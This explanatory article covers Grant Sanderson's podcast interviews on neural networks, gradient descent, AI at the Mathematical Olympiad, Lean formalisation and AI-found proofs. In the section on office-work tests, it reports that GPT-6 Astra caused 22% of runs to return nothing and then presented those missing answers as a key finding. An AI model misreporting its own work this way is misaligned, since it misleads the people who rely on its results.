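# Grant Sanderson's podcast interviews on neural networks, AI and mathematics

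## What are these interviews, and what did Sanderson say about neural networks?

Grant Sanderson makes 3Blue1Brown, a YouTube channel that explains mathematics with computer animation. He studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford University and then produced lessons for Khan Academy, a free online school, mostly on multivariable calculus. The channel has been his main work since the end of 2016, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Against all odds, popular math animator Grant Sanderson wooed into the redwoods* (2026). In 2017 he began a series on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the program's numbers, called parameters, on examples until its outputs are good. In the first videos, Sanderson builds a network that reads handwritten digits. In later ones, from 2024, he explains the kind of network behind ChatGPT.

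Grant Sanderson discussed his views on artificial intelligence in four long podcast interviews between 2020 and 2026. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at MIT, hosted the first two on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The first, on 7 January 2020, is mostly about mathematics, and AI comes up mainly when they discuss how to explain a neural network to a newcomer. The second, on 23 August 2020, covers what is beautiful in neural networks and what to make of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had recently released. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text.

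Dwarkesh Patel hosted the other two. He opened the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson (@3blue1brown)* (12 October 2023) by asking about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. He asked whether an AI that won gold there would simply be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most tasks. Sanderson doubted it. He guessed that a winning system would train partly on proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (30 June 2026), Sanderson called the IMO "old news", and Patel now asked what it would mean for AI to settle the great open problems, and whether people would understand the answers.

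### Examples before definitions

Sanderson said in January 2020 that he does not think people come to understand mathematics by starting with general definitions. Courses usually start that way, with a lecturer who defines a vector space, lists its properties and derives the rest of linear algebra from them. Sanderson instead starts with the most concrete example he can, such as one particular arrow on the screen or one particular list of numbers. He gives the general definition only after the viewer has seen several cases and begun to feel what they share, so the formula describes a similarity the viewer has already noticed. If the formula comes first, the viewer has to remember symbols that don't yet mean anything until the examples arrive, "assuming someone's still with you."

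Sanderson admitted that his instinct is still to write the abstract sentence first, and he then has to reverse the order. Animation helps him be concrete, because code that draws a vector has to specify the arrow's direction and length. His example was a topology video that presents a proof that every closed loop in the plane passes through the four corners of some rectangle. The proof relies on a surface in three dimensions but includes no picture of it. Sanderson had to do a good deal of extra work to plot the surface, which looked like the Sydney Opera House.

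Fridman asked Sanderson who the judge in his head was, the one who decides that a script is bad. Sanderson said it was his past self, before he understood the subject, since that is the only ignorant person he really knows. This has a drawback, which he illustrated with his video on quaternions, a four-part number system. He had wanted to see what quaternions do in four dimensions, and he found a way to show it that delighted him. But most people who look up quaternions are robotics engineers or graphics programmers who want to rotate things in three dimensions, and he would not recommend the video to them.

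With neural networks, Sanderson had trouble deciding when a script was finished. A script about a problem is finished once someone who did not understand the solution could follow it, but a network has no solution to explain. Fridman, who had seen the basic introduction countless times, pointed out that one could approach the subject from physics, neuroscience, robotics or statistics and make a completely different video each time. Sanderson's loose rule was to stop once the script asks a meaningful question and answers it. He still has to choose the question, so he could still make the quaternion mistake. In 2023 he explained the difficulty more fully to Patel, saying that the best explanation depends on who is learning. Chapter 12 of a textbook may be excellent for someone who has read the first eleven chapters, but a video for everybody can't assume any shared preparation.

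### One rule, many layers

When Fridman asked in August 2020 what was most beautiful about neural networks, Sanderson chose the layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another in the same two steps. First it multiplies the list by a matrix, a grid of parameters, so that each result is a weighted sum of the inputs. Then it passes each result through a nonlinearity, a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If h is the input list, W the matrix and f the nonlinearity, the layer computes f(Wh).

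Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by several matrices in turn has the same effect as multiplying once by their product. With the nonlinearity in between, each new layer can represent combinations that the previous layer could not.

Sanderson was struck by how different the results look from one layer to the next. He cited the work of Chris Olah, a researcher who makes pictures of what the individual units, or neurons, in a network respond to. Olah had studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image, after they were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Neurons near the input respond to low-level features such as texture. Further in, some respond to eyes, and further still, to whole animals such as cats, dogs or deer. The parameters differ from layer to layer, so "the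 same piece of math" means the same form of calculation with different numbers in it. The network learns the numbers that detect eyes during training, without a programmer writing them in.

In January he had described people doing something similar. Whenever Fridman moved his head, the image on Sanderson's retina changed entirely, but Sanderson still saw the same person. He called this abstraction, meaning that many different inputs are grouped under one idea, and suggested that artificial intelligence does something like it. The layered network was a mathematical object that did this automatically and was simple enough to write on one line.

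Sanderson again explained networks through geometry in a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz. As in January, he started with a concrete arrow before moving to higher dimensions. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and he asked the audience to think of the list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distances and angles between points indicate how closely two ideas are related. UC Santa Cruz reports that his animations showed networks warping and folding this space to sort its contents.

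### Why gradient descent is practical

The standard way to find a neural network's parameters during training is gradient descent. It repeatedly measures the error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Fridman found it very surprising that such a dumb procedure reaches good solutions, given how rugged the error surface is.

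Sanderson was less surprised that good solutions exist. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and he thought that with so many, some settings would naturally behave intelligently. He was more interested in how to find one of those settings efficiently, and he credited the network's layers with making this possible. They let one break the derivative, which measures how fast the error changes as a parameter changes, into steps that are practical for a computer to calculate.

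A network with one neuron in each of two layers can illustrate this. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 3, and the correct output is 2. All the values are positive, so the nonlinearity that zeroes negative numbers leaves them unchanged. The first neuron gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the second gives 3 × 1 = 3. The output is too high by 1, so the squared error is 1.

Now work backward from the error:

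- The squared error changes at 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 times the rate of the output.
- The output is the second weight times 1, so the gradient for the second weight is 2 × 1 = 2.
- The output is also 3 times the first neuron's value, so the error changes at 2 × 3 = 6 times the rate of that value.
- That value is the first weight times 2, so the gradient for the first weight is 6 × 2 = 12.

A direct check confirms this: raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 increases the output to 3.06 and the error to about 1.124, so the error rises by roughly 12 times the change in the weight. Gradient descent therefore lowers both weights, the first by six times as much as the second. If it subtracts a hundredth of each gradient, the weights become 0.38 and 2.98, the output drops to about 2.26, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.07.

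The third line saves computation because the 6 already summarizes everything that happens after the first neuron. The calculation for the first weight can reuse it instead of starting again from the error. In a large network, one backward pass gives the gradients for all the parameters and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Testing each of GPT-3's parameters separately would take about 175 billion runs for a single step.

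Sanderson's point is correct, although the trick works with any chain of smooth operations, not only tidy layers. But his point explains only half of what had puzzled Fridman, because steps that take little computation don't necessarily lead to a good solution. Fridman suggested that good solutions are so plentiful that the procedure is almost certain to find one. He compared this with the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that a surprising share of all possible programs do something interesting.

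Sanderson replied that interesting programs may be common, but ones with a short description are rare. He brought up a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about sending messages over a noisy line. Shannon proved that very good error-correcting codes exist by showing that a code picked at random would almost certainly be close to the best possible. It then took decades to find a practical code that came near the limit, because using a random one means storing an impossibly large table. A network's rule is short even when its list of parameters is enormous, which I take to be why he kept returning to the rule.

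### GPT-3 and the limits of pattern recognition

Fridman asked Sanderson about GPT-3 a few months after its release, and Sanderson said he had not looked into its workings closely enough to speak intelligently about them. His favorite demonstration came from Tim Blais, who runs the music and science channel A Capella Science. Blais gave the model, which was trained on text from before COVID-19, a short description of a new virus emerging in Wuhan and asked it to describe the following months one by one. Its descriptions of January and February were, in Sanderson's words, "shockingly in line with what's reasonable", but the account then turned into a zombie apocalypse.

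Fridman remarked that many such demonstrations fail and that people show the good ones. Sanderson still saw value in the model, because much of writing is getting a lot of material onto the page and then cutting it down, and a person could refine what the machine generated. This can work even with a high failure rate, as long as the person can tell good output from bad.

Fridman had noticed that GPT-3 struggled with number sequences, and Sanderson was not surprised. Someone continuing the Fibonacci numbers forms hypotheses (perhaps each term depends on the ones before it, perhaps each is a fixed multiple of the last) and tests them, rather than just recalling that 21 tends to follow 13. Intuition suggests which hypotheses to try, and he thought GPT-3 was extremely good at the sort of intuition people acquire from seeing many examples. His scripts rely on the same intuition when they put examples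 before definitions, and he was careful not to belittle it: "Pattern recognition is most of understanding." In mathematics, though, someone who finds a pattern still has to prove it or at least explain it.

He illustrated this with one of his earliest videos, which is about counting the regions inside a circle when every pair of points on it is joined by a straight line and no three lines cross at the same spot. One point gives 1 region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31, though almost everyone expects 32.

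The correct formula follows from drawing the lines one at a time. The empty circle is one region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line that it crosses inside the circle. The total is therefore 1, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There is one line for each pair of points, which makes C(n,2). Any four points form a quadrilateral whose two diagonals cross once, and every crossing arises from exactly one such set of four, which makes C(n,4). So n points give

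C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1

regions. For five points that is 5 + 10 + 1 = 16, for six it is 15 + 15 + 1 = 31, and for seven it is 57, well short of 64.

The early doubling occurs because the formula adds the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that begins 1, n − 1. A complete row always adds up to a power of two, and with up to five points the row has at most five entries, so the formula includes them all. With six points the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the formula leaves out the final 1.

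Sanderson was interested in how quickly people jump to powers of two. Nothing about the problem suggests doubling, since a new point does not cut every existing region in half. An experienced mathematician senses this and distrusts the pattern, while a student continues it. Fridman objected that for some sequences compressing the internet might be enough, because the pattern already appears somewhere in the text. He had a point, so the circle problem is a poor test for a language model, which could produce 31 from memory because the puzzle is famous. The habit of distrust Sanderson cared about would show only on a problem that nobody had written up.

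He said he would be very impressed by an algorithm that had this habit and added, "I bet we'll get there," but gave no date. *Math Vs Machine* (Gutiérrez and Wheeler, 2026) follows the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who in less than four years watched AI go from struggling with basic arithmetic to solving problems that baffle the best mathematicians. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A result that came up on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June is more like the circle example. An AI had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, showing that the pattern mathematicians expected does not hold.

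### Manim and the coding assistants

Sanderson makes his animations with Manim, a Python library he wrote. It began as a personal project in his last year at Stanford. He wanted to show functions, which most software would draw as graphs, as movements that carry inputs to outputs, and he made the first video to prove to himself that the project was done. He told Patel that the project would have been "strikingly inefficient" as a plan for making YouTube videos. In 2020 he advised others to use Manim only where programming is worth the effort, as with loops, conditions or scenes that vary with a parameter, and to use ordinary presentation software for moving text around.

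A Manim animation is text until a computer renders it, so writing one looks like an obvious job for a language model. In August 2020, someone wrote to Sanderson with the idea of describing an animation to GPT-3 in English and having the model write the code. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he joked that they were trying to put him out of a job. He said he would be surprised if the idea worked as stated, though some variant might.

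By October 2023 he had tried coding assistants, including Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. He found them excellent for learning an unfamiliar library but nearly useless for his own, Manim. He had expected to be the first YouTuber to automate the work, but "it doesn't work." One practical problem was that the assistant dealt only in text, while what matters is how the picture looks. Another was that Manim has two versions, his own and one that a community of users maintains, and models trained on both tended to mix them and produce code that would not run. He also rarely comments his code, because he writes each scene for a single video, so the models had few examples that paired a description with a result.

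Patel countered with *Sparks of AGI*, a Microsoft Research paper in which a model revised code in the typesetting language LaTeX to change the rendered image as requested. Sanderson granted that better documentation might have given the assistants a fairer chance with Manim. But it would not have solved his main difficulty, because he often cannot say in English what he wants on the screen until he works it out by writing the code. A comment precise enough for an assistant to expand would be harder to write than the code itself, and where the code feels clumsy he prefers to change the library. He gave much the same reason for not hiring a video editor, saying that he decides what the piece should be by making the small cuts.

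The practical obstacles are smaller now. Current models can read images and run the code they write, so an assistant can draft a Manim scene, render it, inspect the frames and correct its mistakes, including those caused by confusing the two versions. This most helps people who know what they want to see but don't know Manim. It saves Sanderson less work, because he finds out what he wants to see by programming it.

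## Does an AI that excels at mathematics excel at everything?

In the 2023 conversation, Patel suggested that an AI with an IMO gold medal would be "coming after podcasters and video animators." He thought the problems require so much creativity that a machine able to solve them could take over a substantial fraction of human jobs, which was roughly what he meant by AGI. Sanderson replied that ten people would define AGI in ten slightly different ways, but all seemed to want a sudden change, which he doubted would come. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already felt general to him because a single training method had produced something that could attempt a very wide range of tasks. It was better than most people at contest mathematics but worse than the best, and he thought a gold medal would add one more domain to those AI had mastered.

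He expected the medal to be a historic moment, much more like the computer victories at chess and Go than the Industrial Revolution. Other obstacles kept AI out of most jobs. The models of 2023 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they could not make connections over long periods, build relationships or understand someone's point of view. A medal-winning AI would be a more helpful tool, in the way that Mathematica, a program for algebra and calculus, is helpful.

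Patel was surprised that Sanderson wasn't more impressed. He said a chess program can get a long way by narrowing down the possible moves, but an IMO problem often depends on an abstraction that appears neither in the problem nor in any earlier test. The circle puzzle from Sanderson's early video is a small example, since the question never mentions the sets of four points that solve it. A contestant has to find that kind of link and then carry it through perhaps fifty steps of proof. Patel thought much valuable work started from the same skill, so a machine with it should be useful almost everywhere.

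Sanderson agreed about the creativity. He compared it with image generators that could draw a mountain landscape out of quartz and gemstones, which takes more than a literal idea of a landscape. But he thought Go players would describe their game in the same terms. Go has far too many continuations for search alone, so a program as strong as AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players, must have some higher-level structure in its play. Even so, AlphaGo did not replace office workers.

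Sanderson's comparison with AlphaGo was weak in one respect, because AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas language models in 2023 were already writing code and essays. The comparison would fit well if a specialized system won the IMO, but a win by a general language model would give Patel more reason to expect the skill to carry over.

### Silver with Lean, gold in English

Sanderson expected training on Lean proofs to work somewhat like AlphaGo's training. The system would generate many proofs and learn which were valid, with proofs in English to balance the formal ones. Google DeepMind announced a similar approach in July 2024. Its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean and learned from those that Lean verified.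 People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the system spent up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, enough for gold, with complete solutions to five of the six problems. Both companies used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. The contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Sanderson's description fits the silver-medal result quite accurately, but it fits the gold-medal results less well.

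The gold medal therefore went to the kind of system that supported Patel's side of the argument. But when the two men met again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel said Sanderson's answer had turned out to be "very wise and correct". AI had improved generally, and winning the medal had not been a decisive moment.

Part of Sanderson's explanation was that the contest is less creative than it looks. The "dirty secret" is that students can train for many of the problems, although the designers try to set ones that nobody can train for. He also described AI's abilities as spiky, with mathematics as one of the spikes, and said that mathematics has spikes of its own.

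Geometry was the clearest case. After the translation, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds. Sanderson called it a brute-force solver, which describes the half of the program that mechanically derives everything that follows from the given facts. The other half is a language model that proposes extra points and lines when the derivation gets stuck. Students can also use brute force, by putting many figures into coordinates and working through the algebra.

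Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, was the "wild card", because its problems are more playful and look like puzzles. The IMO has six problems from four categories, so some categories appear twice, and in 2024 combinatorics was one of them. The system solved neither combinatorics problem but solved the other four perfectly, earning seven points for each and 28 in total. Sanderson thought it would have won gold if a second geometry problem had replaced one of the combinatorics problems.

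### The snail problem

Sanderson wanted to build the first episode of a new video series on AI and mathematics around one of the problems the AI had failed on. He and his colleagues had started interviewing mathematicians for the series more than a year before the June conversation, and they already noticed a different tone about AI in the 2026 interviews than in those from mid-2025. No episodes existed yet, and he expected production to take at least another couple of months.

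He didn't name the problem because he didn't want to spoil the episode. He said that many very smart students had failed on it, as had Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, and that people were angry enough to call it a troll problem. An almost "brain-dead" approach beats the elegant one that looks as if it must be right, so nobody can prove that the elegant one is the best possible. This description fits Problem 5 of the 2024 contest, about a snail named Turbo, but not the problem that both gold-medal systems missed in 2025, where the obvious arrangement is wrong and the best one is ingenious.

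Turbo's board has 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Hidden monsters occupy 2022 of the cells, with exactly one in every row except the first and last, and at most one in each column. Turbo starts anywhere in the top row and moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways. If he meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. How many attempts does he need to be certain of reaching the bottom row?

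The monsters occupy 2022 different columns, so one column is empty. Turbo could find it by going straight down each column in turn, but that might take 2023 attempts. The answer is three, though a well-trained contestant looks for a more efficient search and expects the number of attempts to depend on the size of the board.

On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. Suppose that it is not at either end of the row. Its column contains no other monster, so every cell below it is safe, and he only has to get around it:

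- On the second attempt he goes down just to the left of the monster into the third row, steps sideways so that he is directly below it, and continues straight down.
- If a monster stops him in the third row, he does the same on the right. The third row has only one monster, so this route is open.

If the first monster is at the end of its row, say on the left, Turbo can't pass it on both sides. On his second attempt he starts in the second column and descends in a staircase, alternating one cell down and one cell right. If he meets a monster on the way, every cell to its left in that row is safe. On the third attempt he follows the staircase to the row above the monster and steps down one column to the left of where the staircase does. He then walks left to the first column, whose only monster is now above him, and goes straight down.

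Two attempts cannot guarantee success, because the first cell he enters in the second row may contain a monster, and on the next attempt the first cell he enters in the third row may contain one too.

Sanderson thought that an ordinary person might do well on this problem if it were presented as a brain teaser. A contestant has to forget that it is an IMO problem and ignore years of training in what such answers look like. He suggested that AI might eventually be better than people at setting aside such expectations, since one can give several copies of a model different instructions, such as telling one to prove a statement and another to disprove it. It isn't clear that the 2024 system failed for the same reason as the students. A puzzle about moves and strategies is awkward to express in Lean, and that alone may explain the failure.

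### Why mathematics moved first

The usual explanation for AI's rapid progress in mathematics is verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer produces by checking whether an answer is right. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the successes score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. It then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these scores.

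Patel thought that this left out something important, which he called "grindability". His example was the use of ordinary websites, where AI had been slow to improve even though it is easy to check success, such as whether an event was booked. The task is hard to repeat many times. Amazon would soon block a company that ran a thousand copies of the same checkout at once, and building an imitation of every website takes a lot of work. Current training methods need a great many attempts to learn a skill, so AI has trouble learning a task it can't easily repeat, even when the result can be checked.

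Code avoids this difficulty because a company can copy a software project hundreds of times and ask the model to add the same feature to each copy. Every attempt starts from the same place, so whatever differs between a success and a failure must explain the result. If the starting points varied, one of the two successes in the example above might have succeeded only because it had an easier start. People can't replay a day of trading in the markets or the building of a business in this way.

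Patel offered this as an outsider's naive theory, and it is plausible. Even if it is right, websites could become easier for AI, since a company with enough money can build imitations of them. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released after the interview, lists computer use and web browsing among the model's strengths. An AI can also be better at one subject than another when both meet the two conditions. Mathematics and software are both easy to check and to repeat, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record on a combined index of mathematics tests while trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the equivalent index for software.

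Sanderson also suspected that language models are an unreliable check on the quality of writing. They seem able to tell an A student essay from a B, but he thought they were probably much worse at telling an A essay from something a person would choose to read, and might even prefer the less insightful piece. Training a model against such a judge would then produce more A essays rather than more writing that people would choose to read.

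### What Lean is good for

Patel doubted that Lean explained much of the recent progress, because OpenAI's published reasoning for its unit-distance result contained no Lean. Sanderson agreed that the change from Lean in 2024 to English in 2025 supported Patel's view. Patel also said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained one model to judge proofs written in English and another to check the first model's judgments. Sanderson still saw two uses for Lean that plain English could not easily replace.

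Sanderson imagined an AI that runs for years without supervision. He would give it its own copy of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and tell it simply to extend the library. Volunteers add to Mathlib slowly because formal proofs take so much labor. The AI could invent conjectures and definitions, and Lean would reject any faulty proof, so people could "look away for ten years" and come back to see what it had produced. AlphaGo's successors improved in a similar way by playing against themselves.

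The comparison with Go is only partly right, because a game of Go ends with a winner and a library of theorems has nothing equivalent. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth caring about. Sanderson recognized this and proposed a second model to steer the work toward useful results. He also mentioned a project Tao had discussed that tries to search all possible algebras by varying their basic rules. Most sets of rules produce nothing interesting, but occasionally one has many consequences, and mathematicians may later find a reason to study it.

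The other use was to help mathematicians decide which proofs are worth their time. Sanderson described a worry that he credited to the mathematician Alex Kontorovich. If AI systems produced ten papers a day and 99 in every 100 were correct, a reader would meet a wrong paper about every ten days without knowing which one it was, and finding the error could take longer than reading the rest. A proof that has passed Lean may still be painful to understand, but the effort won't go into a false result. Sanderson said that "every other field would kill for" that assurance.

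Evidence for this second use appeared within months. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom Math put the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the classification is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

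The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record, as well as many misprints and other small errors. The most serious problem concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, so Axiom had to prove it another way. These errors were in human work that specialists had relied on for decades, whereas Kontorovich was worried about machine-written papers.

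Anthropic did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have accepted a proof since the 1990s. Dozens of agents took 11 days to produce Anthropic's first complete Lean version in September 2026. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the company's next model, Fable 5.2, did it again in 30 hours.

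Lean guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its definitions. Sanderson did not mention that a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement to make sure they mean what mathematicians intend, though this is far less work than reading 43 million lines.

People had chosen both theorems and already knew how to prove them, so neither project involved the unsupervised explorer of Sanderson's first idea. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the plan they gave the agents at the start. An unsupervised explorer would now have more to build on. Axiom reports in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* that it has also translated a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into a library of about 16 million lines, which AI agents can import into new proofs.

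### Mathematics scores and office work

GPT-6 Astra allows a fairly direct test of what Sanderson said in 2023. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch also tested six models, including Astra, on 11 realistic tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

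In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models' work against the standards they use for employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had handed it in. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment.

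For example, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low in a small experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, a conclusion that would be worthless even if the arithmetic were perfect.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

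These results support Sanderson's claim that mathematical skill is different from readiness for a job, but they are weaker evidence of how large the gap is. The tasks are few and come from one demanding employer, and meeting 65% of a list of requirements does not mean being 65% of the way to automation. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the average leaves out work that AI has already partly taken over. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, so the gap may also be closing quickly if the two rounds are comparable.

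Sanderson was less accurate about the obstacles. Models can now take in far more text than in 2023, and Epoch's examples do not look like memory failures. GPT-6 Astra had all the information it needed to trace the missing answers to its own setting. His remark about understanding where someone is coming from has held up better. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

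Sanderson's doubt that AGI would arrive as a distinct step has held up too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Patel's 2023 test was whether AI could take over a substantial fraction of human jobs. Mollick's definition doesn't cover most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

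## What can AI discover in mathematics, and will people understand it?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel raised a common worry that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, at the time the most famous open problem in mathematics, without improving people's understanding. Sanderson answered that it would depend on the proof, and he could imagine three quite different ones.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

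ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. Its zeros are the values of s where ζ(s) = 0. Some are easy to find, at the negative even numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have real part 1/2, so that they lie on one vertical line. If so, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the count of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

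Each zero adds a wave to that count. When counting up to x, a zero with real part b adds a wave that grows roughly like xᵇ. If x is a trillion, then ignoring smaller factors, a zero on the line adds a wave of at most about a million, while a zero with real part 0.7 would add one of about 250 million.

### Three ways to prove it

One way AI could make discoveries is by connecting fields, which Sanderson calls throwing a "lightning bolt" between them. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery worked out how often two zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie a given distance apart. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognized the formula because it also describes the eigenvalues of random Hermitian matrices, which physicists use to model the energy levels of atomic nuclei. If the average spacing is 1, the formula for distance u is 1 − (sin πu / πu)². At u = 0.1 this is about 0.03, so pairs that close are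 about thirty times rarer than if the zeros fell at random.

Sanderson left open whether this link would help to prove anything. But an AI that knows both subjects should notice such a resemblance without a conversation like Montgomery and Dyson's. He thought people would easily follow a proof that connects two fields, since experts already know the fields and only have to see where the connection starts and ends.

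Another way is to build a new theory, which he called a "mountain". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof links elliptic curves (curves with equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b) to modular forms (functions with an unusual amount of symmetry). Mathematicians had to build both theories before anyone could ask whether they were connected.

People would need much longer to understand an entirely new theory, and Sanderson wasn't sure whether an AI's theory would resemble a great mathematician's or look alien. The closest precedent he knew was a Japanese mathematician's attempt to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about how adding numbers affects their prime factors. Experts spent years learning the new theory behind it, and Sanderson thought the proof was probably wrong. Checking an AI's proof in Lean would show whether it was correct before experts spent years on it, but they would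 still have to learn the theory.

The AI might also just work harder and produce a thousand pages of direct argument that people learn little from. Sanderson still thought this would be hugely helpful, because most research consists of being wrong, and someone trying to digest a correct proof at least knows that the argument works.

The distinction is also relevant to Patel's earlier question about jobs. Sanderson does not need a video editor who can connect quantum physics with number theory. But an AI that could build the right new theory would be so intelligent that he would be surprised if it didn't affect the rest of the economy.

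### The connections of spring 2026

Both of Sanderson's recent examples of connection came from the thousands of problems that Paul Erdős wrote down. In the unit-distance problem, a large square grid of n points with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs one unit apart, because most points have four neighbors at that distance. Shrinking the grid so that points once 5 apart are now 1 apart gives more pairs. Since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², most points now have twelve neighbors one unit away, and the grid has about 6n pairs.

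Lengths that arise in still more ways give still more pairs. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for every positive ε, however small, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed positive δ there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs.

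Kontorovich called the result brilliant on a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). He was most interested that a week later people used its ideas to show that the sum-product conjecture is false too. The conjecture was that for any set of n numbers, the number of different sums of two members, the number of different products, or both must be close to n². For example, the set 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 gives 15 different sums but only 9 different products. This is good evidence for Sanderson's claim about connections, because people could not have reused the proof so quickly without understanding it.

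Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. The question is whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a of such a set can exceed 1 by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. Sanderson described the AI's idea as a Markov chain run "from the bottom up". A Markov chain is a random walk whose next step depends only on its current position.

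The walk repeatedly multiplies its current number by a random prime power. Every number it visits therefore divides the next, so one walk can hit a primitive set at most once, and the probabilities of hitting each member add up to at most 1. The step probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in number theory, which gives every power of a prime p the weight log p. With these step probabilities, the walk hits a large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a), which yields the bound. Sanderson argued that a specialist who hears the two ingredients would know how to continue.

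Kontorovich explained some of these successes by saying that existing techniques can solve a fair number of open problems if someone with the right background looks at them. An AI that tries a thousand problems and solves 1% of them produces ten good papers a year, which he called a fantastic career.

Sanderson said he would be surprised if AI did not find many more connections in the next three years. He expected them to matter most in work such as the Langlands program, a decades-long search for links between distant parts of mathematics. Researchers there often look for a connection before they know which problem it will solve, so he thought they would have to judge whether an AI had found the right one.

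### Galois and the hundred-year wait

Patel suggested looking next for good questions and good definitions. Sanderson agreed but doubted that either could become a benchmark, because a benchmark needs a clear pass or fail. OpenAI could make a headline out of the unit-distance result, but a claim that its model had thought of a really good conjecture would impress nobody.

His example was group theory, the study of symmetry, which grew out of a problem about equations. The quadratic formula solves equations of degree two. Italian mathematicians had found formulas for degrees three and four, but for centuries nobody could find one for degree five.

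Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied how expressions change when their letters are reordered. Four letters have 24 orderings, but ab + cd takes only three values: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. This reduces an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To do the same for degree five, Lagrange would have needed an expression in five letters that takes three or four values under the 120 orderings, and none exists. Some take one or two values, but they don't simplify the equation enough.

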